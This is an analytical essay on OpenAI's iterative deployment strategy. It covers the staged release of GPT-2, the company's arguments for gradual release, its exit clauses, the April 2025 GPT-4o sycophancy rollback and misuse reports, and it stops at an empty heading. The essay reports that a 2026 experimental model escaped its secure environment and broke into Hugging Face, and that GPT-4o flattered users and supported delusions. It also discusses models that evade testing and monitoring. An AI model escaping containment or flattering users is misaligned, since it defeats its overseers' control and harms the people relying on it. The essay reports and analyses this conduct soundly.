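# Iterative deployment: OpenAI's case for gradual release, and whether it would survive without rivals

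## What is iterative deployment, and where did it come from?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing gradually more capable AI systems to users and learning from each one before releasing the next. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has adopted it as a principle, arguing that gradual release gives society time to adapt to AI and reveals problems while the stakes are still low. Critics suspect that OpenAI is using safety to justify releases it needs to make for commercial reasons, since it sells access to its models and competitors would sell access to theirs if it held back. If the critics are right, a developer with no close rival might release its models late, to a few people, or not at all.

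The learning in that definition matters as much as the releasing. Software companies ship new versions all the time, but a developer that changes nothing in response to what users do learns nothing from its releases. For iterative deployment to work as a safety measure, what the developer learns from one model's use has to be able to change the next release and, in a bad case, stop it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi supports iterative deployment for present models, but says it is a good policy only if the developer uses it in part to work out when to stop.

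### The release options

A developer can deploy a finished model in several ways, which differ in how many people can use it and how much control the developer keeps. The most closed is *internal deployment*, in which the company uses the model itself, whether or not outsiders can use it too. In a *restricted release*, only selected users get access, such as security firms or vetted testers. A *general release* makes the model available to any customer, through an app or through a programming interface (API) that other companies' software can call. The developer still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can monitor use, block requests or withdraw the model. It gives up that power if it publishes *open weights*, the model's trained numerical parameters, because anyone can then copy, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them.

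In a *staged release*, a developer moves one model along this ladder in steps, either by publishing smaller versions before larger ones or by gradually giving more users access. Iterative deployment, by contrast, concerns a succession of models. Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

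This is why thezvi separates open from closed iterative deployment. A developer that keeps the weights can justify moving faster because it has better remedies if something goes wrong.

### Whether, in what steps, and to whom

"Iterative deployment" covers three separate decisions: whether to release a model, how much more capable each release should be than the last, and who should get access. People who argue about it often defend one of these and attack another.

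Much of OpenAI's case compares a gradual arrival of powerful AI with a sudden one. Given that the public will encounter the technology sooner or later, this comparison favours small steps over large ones. It is less helpful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because the developer could keep that model inside the company for another year, or use it to make products without ever selling access to it.

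Developers can't fully control how much changes between releases, since training a new model can produce a bigger jump than they planned. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer deploys very often and changes little between releases. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its systems may differ a good deal from those it has already deployed.

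OpenAI's official version of iterative deployment does not commit the company to general release of everything it builds. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, its March 2025 statement, OpenAI allows for a future in which a model's risks become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, it might test the model in secure settings, deploy it into constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies the AI has developed without releasing the AI itself.

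How a developer settles these questions depends partly on how close its rivals are. A *secure lead* is one that the developer expects no rival to close before its own next model is ready. The definition is based on what the developer expects because it acts on its beliefs about rivals and cannot see most of what they have, including models deployed only internally. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019, when it was the only organisation known to have a finished language model as large as GPT-2. OpenAI reported that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, although none had published a full-size copy. It added that these conversations were difficult because they required candour about proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to approach.

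Because of the same ignorance, a developer may not know that it is ahead. If rivals publish nothing, they may have nothing, or they may have a comparable model they haven't announced. A developer with a safe lead may therefore go on behaving as if the race were close, and its conduct in that period would be poor evidence of what it would do if it knew about the lead.

### The staged release of GPT-2

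GPT-2 was the first model that OpenAI held back and then released in stages. It generated text by predicting the next word, and it could write coherent passages of a page or more, though only about half the time even on subjects that its training data covered well. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, in *Better language models and their implications*. It declined to publish that version and released a much smaller one instead, then released the rest over nine months.

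| Date (2019) | Version made public | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million parameters | Published a paper and sampling code; withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model |
| May | 345 million | Shared the two larger versions with partners in AI and security; published samples of output from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Published a technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
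| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published the weights, a detector for GPT-2 text and a model card describing the model's biases |

(OpenAI's later documents give the two smallest versions as 124 and 355 million, and the May announcement gave the third as 762 million. They are the same models.)

OpenAI said it withheld the model because it feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and allow more time to discuss publication.

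Many researchers thought the fear was exaggerated, and some took the announcement for a publicity stunt, as Nolan recounts. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the research group fast.ai, made a case for publishing the full model, without claiming to know the right answer. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* took the opposite view, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that considering how released models could be misused was the only sustainable way for AI research to continue.

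The May update named the method staged release and defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, meant to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. OpenAI judged the 345-million-parameter version riskier than the smallest and much less risky than the largest. It also wrote that its choice was informed by the fact that many actors could already train systems about as capable as the version it was releasing. So in 2019, before it had a language model on the market, OpenAI already considered release less risky because of other developers.

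In August OpenAI reported what it had learned between releases. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI also reported that automatic detectors reached only the low to mid 90s in percentage accuracy, when a usable detector would need 99.9 per cent or better. The company said the findings on persuasion made it generally more cautious, and released the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement. It expected to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the version just released changed its mind.

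In November 2019, OpenAI published the Cornell group's credibility scores for GPT-2 by model size: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It treated the small last increase as a reason to release the full model. That reasoning has a weakness that applies to iterative deployment in general. A developer that compares each step only with the previous one will find every step small if it takes enough of them, so the total increase can grow without any single decision looking serious.

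Research partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacism and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot see what people do with their copies. Most of what OpenAI learned about the full model before November came from a handful of research partners who had access to it under agreement, rather than from public use of the smaller versions.

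OpenAI did not speed up the last step of GPT-2's release when rivals built larger models. Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released larger language models since the summer. It kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Waiting did it little harm, because GPT-2 was a research result that OpenAI was not selling.

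### From GPT-3 to a doctrine

GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). OpenAI had eventually published GPT-2's weights, but it never published GPT-3's. It ran the model on its own servers and gave approved applicants access through an API, which it later opened more widely. This let OpenAI charge for access, watch how people used the model, and cut off those who abused it.

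OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research release", and its launch post called the system the latest step in the company's "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems". The company credited the system's safeguards to lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, its model for writing code. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers could already use other models in that series. It was a modest step in capability, but it drew an enormous audience, which OpenAI had not foreseen. In an account quoted by Willison (2023), staff bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000; a million came within five days. Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, had not noticed the launch.

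Three months later, OpenAI turned the phrase into a general argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The company said it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with them in the real world, because it considered a gradual transition to a world with AGI better than a sudden one. It also argued that deploying weaker versions first would leave fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right".

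In the 2023 text, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, for instance because releases were arming malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. The text did not specify a measure for detecting such a shift.

OpenAI restated its case in March 2025, in the document on safety and alignment, and described a change of mind. It had once viewed AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Now it saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrives in a single jump, OpenAI argued, a developer can only practise for that moment, and so it treats today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the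 way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment therefore "aids rather than opposes safety".

### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage objected within days. He had been OpenAI's head of policy research and had led the team that advised on preparing for AGI. He left in October 2024 after more than six years, saying that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). By then he was a critic of OpenAI, but he was also a first-hand witness, having co-written the February 2019 announcement and the May update, on which he is listed first.

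Nolan reports that Brundage praised most of the new document but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2. The company had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and in his view this release was wholly consistent with iterative deployment and a forerunner of it. He said "none of it" had rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time.

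His greater worry was how the story was being used. He wrote that the passage seemed to set up a burden of proof under which concerns are treated as alarmist and acting on them requires overwhelming evidence of imminent danger; "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

OpenAI may have softened the passage early on. In the text that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes treating its systems with caution "disproportionate" to their apparent power and not releasing GPT-2. The published version says it "initially" did not release the model. The milder wording was in place by 7 March 2025, when Nolan quoted it. Neither version mentions the staged release.

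The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. None of the announcements of the four stages mentions AGI or a sudden leap in capability. OpenAI described the ordinary, near-term dangers of spam, fakery and abuse. It graded these dangers by model size, expected them to grow as models improved, and used its findings from one version to help decide how to release the next. Outsiders understood the plan the same way before anyone disputed it. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Two of those purposes, studying misuse and giving society time to adapt, reappear in OpenAI's 2025 definition of iterative deployment.

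OpenAI's version is partly right, though. The February post cites the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles for developing AGI, and presents the decision as an early case of a problem that would grow. In November the company finished the staged release partly for the benefit of "developers of future powerful models". The release was therefore partly practice for later models, and more cautious than GPT-2 itself required. But people who expect steady progress also have reason to practise, so this doesn't show that OpenAI expected a sudden leap. Brundage also overstates how closely the release matched iterative deployment. In February OpenAI had withheld the model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and the staged plan appeared in May. All four sizes existed from the start, so OpenAI could not use what it learned from releasing one to build the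 next. Strictly, GPT-2 was a staged release with the aims that OpenAI later gave to iterative deployment. OpenAI's public announcements can't show what people inside the company privately believed about AGI in 2019, and Brundage's testimony is the best evidence of that.

The alarm over GPT-2 can also seem mistaken for reasons unrelated to AGI. Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the announcement and later co-founded the rival developer Anthropic, has since warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, in remarks quoted by Willison. He argues that people are bad at predicting the timing, scale and severity of harm, though he still stands by the 2019 call for governments to monitor AI. In thezvi's view, the fears look silly only in hindsight, because nobody knew what the full model would do in the world. He sees holding it back during testing as the point of going step by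 step.

The 2025 text is less one-sided about the burden of proof than Brundage suggests. In it, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it aims to develop safeguards for dangers that have not yet appeared. But those passages are about building safeguards, while Brundage was talking about when to hold a model back, and that standard has changed. In 2019 OpenAI withheld a model because of harms that nobody had yet observed, while saying that it might be wrong to do so. Under the 2025 wording, there is a case for narrowing access once risks become unacceptable "even relative to benefits", and the company promises to work hard to reduce those risks so that people can have the benefits.

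## Why does OpenAI say that gradual release is safer?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Ten years* (2025) that iterative deployment was "one of our best decisions ever" and had become the industry standard. Four months later, in *Our principles* (2026), he traced the strategy to GPT-2, writing that the company's worry about that model had been misplaced but had led it to discover iterative deployment. This is closer to Brundage's account than OpenAI's March 2025 text was.

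OpenAI has publicly defended gradual release every year since 2022, using five recurring arguments. It says that society adapts better to small changes than to large ones, that real use reveals problems tests miss, that lessons from one model carry over to the next, that holding models back leads to a larger shock later, and that wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. A developer with a secure lead can ignore any argument that works only because another developer would release first. But most of OpenAI's arguments do not mention competitors, so by its own reasoning the company should keep releasing models step by step even if it had no rivals.

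### Small changes are easier to absorb

The adaptation argument assumes that powerful AI will change society a great deal, and that people, policymakers and institutions adjust better to several small changes than to one large one. Between changes, they can try the systems, adjust the economy and pass regulation. The argument also assumes that releasing successively stronger models breaks the large change into small ones. OpenAI concluded in February 2023 that gradual deployment was the best way to bring AGI about, since people could then work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low".

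These premises hold for a company without competitors, which could control the pace better. When several companies sell frontier models, the public gets a new ability as soon as the fastest company releases it, even if the others wait. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) mentions rivals only as a source of pressure to rush. The company had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release. It warned that later models might need longer, and that governments and developers would have to make sure "no one cuts corners to get ahead".

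The argument also assumes that powerful AI will reach the public eventually, since never releasing it would disrupt society even less than releasing it slowly. In 2023, OpenAI said that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable. A company without rivals could not argue that stopping is impossible, since that depends on what other developers do, but it could still argue that stopping is undesirable, because AGI's benefits do not depend on how many companies build it.

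Even so, society can often prepare without a general release. Among other examples, Altman in 2026 described a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, and he wanted defences that work against any pathogen. Public health agencies could build those after a warning, even if nobody sold the model. OpenAI (2024) made a similar point in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that was studying open weights. Security researchers often keep a software flaw quiet until defenders have had time to patch it. OpenAI suggested that the developer of a model with proven severe risks could similarly warn infrastructure operators, or limit access, before releasing it widely.

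Gradual release may also shorten the time it is meant to give society to adapt. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of use, interest and spending on language models. It also brought OpenAI capital and attention. If each release attracts money and competitors, the next one comes sooner, leaving less time in between. A sole leader would run the same risk, because its first product would show everyone else what was possible.

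### What laboratory tests miss

OpenAI tests its models before release, but it said in April 2023 that there was "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a model. OpenAI can monitor the models it hosts, and mistakes with a weak model do less harm than mistakes with a strong one, so it concluded that it should release weaker models early and use the experience to make stronger ones safer. Greg Brockman, its president, argued the same month that "early and frequent contact with reality" helps to avoid unnoticed prediction errors (quoted in Willison, 2023). Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, told the US Senate that much of the company's understanding of AI safety had come from iterative deployment.

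The safety case for gradual release doesn't depend on rivals. If anything, a sole developer has more reason to release, because it can learn only from its own users, while a developer with competitors can also learn something from the abuse of their products.

How widely OpenAI must release a model is a separate question. OpenAI reported in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected, such as spam for dubious medical products. For most of that period OpenAI was still admitting users from a waiting list, so even a limited group had revealed unexpected misuse. It added in a footnote that its approach might not suit every developer or system, and that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment.

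Releasing a model in order to learn from it makes sense only if the developer can notice and survive the worst plausible mistake. Mowshowitz says that if a developer is seriously unsure whether a deployment is safe, it would be strange to respond by deploying, especially when nobody could undo the result. Altman has agreed with part of this. In a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, excerpted in *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said that much of what engineers know about safety would transfer to fields such as self-driving cars, but that AGI safety was "really different", partly because "the irreversible situations are so easy to imagine".

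### Do lessons carry over to the next model?

OpenAI's claim that deployment aids safety depends on its view that AI progress is continuous. The company presented that view as a change of mind in March 2025, but it had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in February 2023. Continuity is a claim about the technology, so if it is true, a company without rivals has the same reason as any other to learn from each release.

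This reasoning has a gap, though, because the danger or the strength of the safeguards can change suddenly even while capability grows smoothly. If engineers drive slightly heavier lorries over a bridge each day, the load rises in small steps, and every crossing succeeds until the bridge collapses.

Mowshowitz makes an objection of this kind. He accepts that there is no sharp line between AGI and what comes before it, but he expects progress to bring sudden *phase changes*, points between one model and the next at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks several may already have happened at OpenAI, with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and Deep Research, a tool that carries out research tasks. He expects the most important ones to come later. He argues that safety methods could fail at about the same point as failures become more dangerous,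 because greater capability causes both.

He gives the example of removing the last human from a task. On what economists call the O-ring view, named after the failed seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the weakest step limits the value of a whole process. If so, an AI that can do almost all of a job would be worth far less than one that can do all of it, so a small gain in ability could have a very large effect.

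OpenAI responds to this kind of uncertainty by layering safeguards, so that several would have to fail before anything went badly wrong. Mowshowitz doubts that the safeguards are independent, because a model that can get around its safety training would probably also be better at getting around testing and monitoring. The safeguards might therefore fail together.

OpenAI conceded part of this in the 2025 text. It said it was wary of assuming that current training methods produce well-behaved models by default, and that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. By this account, lessons transfer least well when the training method changes. The same document describes such a change, to models that reason step by step before answering, which OpenAI wanted to study through real-world use.

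OpenAI can still fairly reply that partial lessons are better than none. A developer that released nothing would reach the same threshold with less information, since laboratory work on older models may not carry over either. So the chance of a threshold ahead is not enough to justify withholding today's model. But it does mean that a developer can't treat one model's clean record as proof that the next is safe, and needs another way to tell when it has reached the threshold.

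By late 2025 OpenAI was no longer assuming that society could adapt in the ordinary way. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two schools of thought and makes proposals for both. The first expects AI to spread like the printing press or the internet, leaving time for people to adjust and for ordinary policy to work. The second expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to develop and spread at a speed humanity has not seen before. If the second view is right, the adaptation argument faces as serious a problem as the claim about lessons, because even successive releases may come too fast for people to absorb.

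### Holding models back and the capability overhang

In the Loizos interview, Altman also warned against waiting, because he wanted people and institutions to get used to AI early, "rather than drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". The premises are that capability grows whether or not the public sees it, that holding models back therefore widens the gap between the AI that exists and the AI people have encountered, and that a wide gap will eventually close with a shock. That gap is the *capability overhang*, and Altman concluded that developers should keep it small by releasing models as they go.

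This is the argument that depends most on rivals. A gap closes only when somebody releases something. Altman described the alternative to early release as putting out "what the whole industry will have in a few years". If any of several companies might move first, none of them controls when the public finds out. A developer with a secure lead could finish three models and release them a year apart, and the public would still see gradual progress. For that developer, a sudden shock would come from theft, a leak, a lead less secure than it believed, or its own decision to release everything at once.

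Altman also told Loizos that the safest world was one in which AGI came soon and the *takeoff*, the climb from there to much stronger systems, was slow. In its February 2023 text, OpenAI said many of its people agreed, partly because an early AGI would leave less of a *compute overhang*. If researchers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, whoever resumed could use all the new computing power at once and advance very fast. But this is an argument against pausing development rather than for releasing models, since a developer could train new models steadily without releasing any. A sole developer that did pause could also choose to resume slowly.

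OpenAI has since given "capability overhang" a different meaning. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. This kind of overhang can exist even when every model is publicly available. In November 2025, after three years of releasing successively stronger models, OpenAI called the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense".

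Altman said that the model behind ChatGPT had already been available to developers for about ten months, and that OpenAI had kept urging them to build a chat product on it, but "people wouldn't quite do it". The public noticed only when OpenAI built one itself. A company can therefore release models in small steps and still surprise people, if most of them first encounter the technology much later, through a single popular product.

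### Power in many hands

Altman has made the argument about power most forcefully in 2026. In April he wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence or power would be decentralised among people, and that the second was much better. He proposed giving as many people as possible access to general AI. In 2023 OpenAI had listed decentralised power as one of several benefits of wide access, along with better research and a broader supply of ideas.

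By June 2026, OpenAI was presenting the wide distribution of AI as a matter of safety. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that concentrated power makes societies fragile. They said a future with widely shared power would be safer because more of the world could help build defences against AI's harms, much as societies built seatbelts, traffic laws and crash testing around the car. In July, according to Samaa TV, Altman said on a podcast that he was "terrified" of a world in which people used fear of AI to reserve it for a small group.

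On this argument, a sole leader has the strongest duty to release, since Altman fears a powerful AI that one company keeps to itself. But release by a monopolist would not give him everything he wants. In 2023 he hoped that AI would become a commodity and said that several AGIs would be better than one. People who rent access to a monopolist's model can do more than before, but the company still sets the price, writes the rules and can cut them off. Publishing the weights would transfer more control, but the company could no longer recall the model. Altman accepts that access is not enough, writing that democratic processes, not laboratories alone, should settle the key decisions about AI.

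The power argument also gives no reason to go slowly. It supports putting AI into many hands, which a developer could do by releasing its strongest model tomorrow. The argument is hard to reconcile with any plan to give dangerous models only to selected users.

### When OpenAI says it would stop

Such plans have been part of OpenAI's position since at least 2023. Its texts contain several exit clauses, which differ in their triggers and in how far the company would retreat.

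| Text | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2023 | The balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifts | "Significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment |
| OpenAI, March 2024 | Tests rate a model's risk as High or Critical | Do not deploy it unless safeguards bring the risk down to Medium or lower |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Risks become unacceptable "even relative to benefits" | Test in secure settings; possibly restrict access, or release what the AI makes "rather than the AI itself" |
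| OpenAI, November 2025 | Developers cannot robustly align and control a superintelligent system | Nobody should deploy it |
| Altman, April 2026 | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems remain unsolved | Work with governments and other developers on them before proceeding; possibly trade some empowerment for resilience |

Only the 2024 clause, which describes OpenAI's safety framework at the time, ties the decision to a rating that the company had defined in advance. Under the others, OpenAI judges when the condition holds. Mowshowitz's worry about timing applies here. He argues that AI capability is growing exponentially, so a developer that, to avoid acting too early, waits for visible harm will act too late. Altman's 2026 essay is more cautious than the 2025 wording that troubled Brundage. Altman wrote there that minimising harm would mean erring on the side of caution under uncertainty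 and relaxing limits as evidence came in.

The 2023 clause lists speeding up an unsafe race as one of the downsides of release, so having rivals is a reason to stop under it. A developer far ahead of everyone would worry less about a race and so have less reason to hold back on that point, unless its release drew others into the race.

The option of releasing what an AI makes, but not the AI itself, would matter most to a company with no close competitors. Suppose a company used a very capable model to design medicines and sold them. The public would benefit greatly but gain no experience of the model. The company would learn nothing about how strangers might abuse the model, and would keep the power it gave them. OpenAI's policy would allow this if the risks were high enough, although most of its arguments for gradual release would no longer apply. A company with close competitors might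 struggle to keep this up, since one of them could sell access to a similar model.

### Gradual release when progress is fast

All five arguments concern what OpenAI releases to the public, but OpenAI also expects the pace of development inside the company to change. In 2023 it wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a slow transition would probably move "pretty quickly in the final stages". Altman and Pachocki now expect that within a few years, AI systems that do AI research will determine the pace of progress. They think such systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

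When capability grows quickly, a developer that releases everything it has can't keep both the steps between models small and the intervals between releases long. Suppose capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every twelve months and a developer releases its latest model every six. Each release is then about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If the doubling time falls to three months and the release schedule stays the same, each release is four times as capable as the last. To get back to steps of 1.4, the developer would have to release every six weeks, and society would have a quarter of the time to adjust to each model.

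In 2023, Brockman proposed deploying successive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during one training run, so that AI would improve in many small steps instead of infrequent major upgrades. This would help people notice trouble early, but it would not give lawmakers any more time.

Another way out is for the company to release modest improvements at a comfortable interval while its internal models get further and further ahead. Competition makes this difficult because a rival could sell a stronger model, so it is mainly an option for a developer with a secure lead. The releases would look gradual from outside, but the company would be learning from users of one model while using a much stronger one itself, and its most serious risks could arise from internal use that customers wouldn't see.

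Something like this happened in July 2026. As Altman described it on the podcast, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a secure computing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI paused the model's training. A careful schedule for public releases could not have prevented the incident, because the model was still in testing.

Altman responded that the industry might have to pace development itself, to give society time to "harden" around new levels of capability, and that any slowdown should avoid the appearance of collusion among the leading laboratories. OpenAI had said in 2023 that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that this might be important for giving society time to adapt even if the technical safety problems did not require it. Altman and Pachocki want an international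 organisation that could make such a slowdown possible, because commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", whereas a developer with a secure lead could slow down without anyone's agreement.

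## Has gradual release helped society adapt and exposed problems early?

OpenAI expects real use to expose problems while they are still small, and each release to leave society better prepared for the next. There is much better evidence on the first claim than on the second, because OpenAI has published detailed accounts of what went wrong with its own products.

### What users noticed and tests missed

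In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI periodically trained the model further to change its behavior and checked each new version in four ways before release, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Automated tests measured personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff used the model at length and judged how it felt. Safety tests focused on direct harm that a malicious user could do. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and examined their ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use.

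The April 2025 update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please its user even when it shouldn't.

The checks gave little warning. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and decided to launch.

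| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reached all users, and OpenAI started two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its standing instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
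| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its detailed account |

Users complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea uncritically and supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised mental health concerns. Its detailed account contains no estimate of how many people were harmed in those few days.

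The episode supports OpenAI's claim in one respect. Within three days, ordinary use exposed a fault that every formal check had missed, and OpenAI could undo the release. OpenAI also learned that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work.

But the release was hardly gradual. OpenAI went from a small trial to all users in two days, and it did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A slower rollout might not have helped much either. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used their ratings as part of its evaluation, and a model that has learned to please users will get good ratings from them. A month-long trial on 1 per cent of users would have reached about five million people and might still have produced good ratings.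 The best early warning came from a few experts inside the company.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before later releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. These changes apply lessons from one release to the next and move some of the work of finding problems back to before release.

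### What criminals and propagandists did with the models

Misuse is harder to find in advance because it depends on the plans of people who do not volunteer as testers. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). The investigators, who work for OpenAI, found that these networks were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and did not see them gaining new offensive abilities from the models.

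OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media advertisements for a fictitious dating service and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and moved its targets to Telegram. There, human staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of "missions". The last step was a demand for one large payment, which the scammers called the "kill".

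A laboratory could have tested whether the model would write a seductive message, but it would have been much less likely to anticipate the scammers' other uses. They used the model to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, to track the performance of departments, and to write daily reports that gave each victim an estimated "kill" value. Users in the network occasionally revealed what they were doing, for instance by asking for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer".

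OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but its main evidence was what the scammers typed, and it could not verify their claims about money. Most of its reports have the same problem. A count of banned networks also doesn't measure how many went undetected, and a rising count could mean more abuse or better detection.

Some of the leads came from outside OpenAI. In 2026 a tip from WhatsApp led the company to a Cambodian network running investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonating police, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026). Conversations in that network mentioned workers' debts, detention and attempts to escape, which suggested that some of the network's ChatGPT users were victims of trafficking. In another case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier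 frauds, and also impersonated the FBI's complaints centre. The FBI warned the public about the scheme in August 2025, six months before OpenAI described it.

OpenAI's refusals had a limited effect. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models that the operators ran themselves.

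On 8 October 2026 OpenAI reported on two more operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It said the Russian one was the widest-reaching influence operation it had yet found. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operatives said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

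ChatGPT contributed little to that operation's success. The Russians used it mostly to write reports to their superiors, and they made less than half of their material with AI. They also ran a fake think tank whose Latin American staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the reporters that the operatives had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

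OpenAI can therefore learn from a public product about crimes that hardly depend on AI, but it often learns about them late. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI traced the earliest article to July 2025, fifteen months before its report, though that date does not show when the operation started using ChatGPT.

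The reports support a modest version of OpenAI's claim. Release exposed misuse, most of it familiar in kind, and OpenAI could ban accounts and share what it had learned. A trial restricted to vetted security firms would have exposed much less, because a Cambodian scam centre, for example, would not have had access. However, the finding that scammers mostly do old things faster is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do, either when used by a criminal or when acting on its own.

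### When the harm comes before the release

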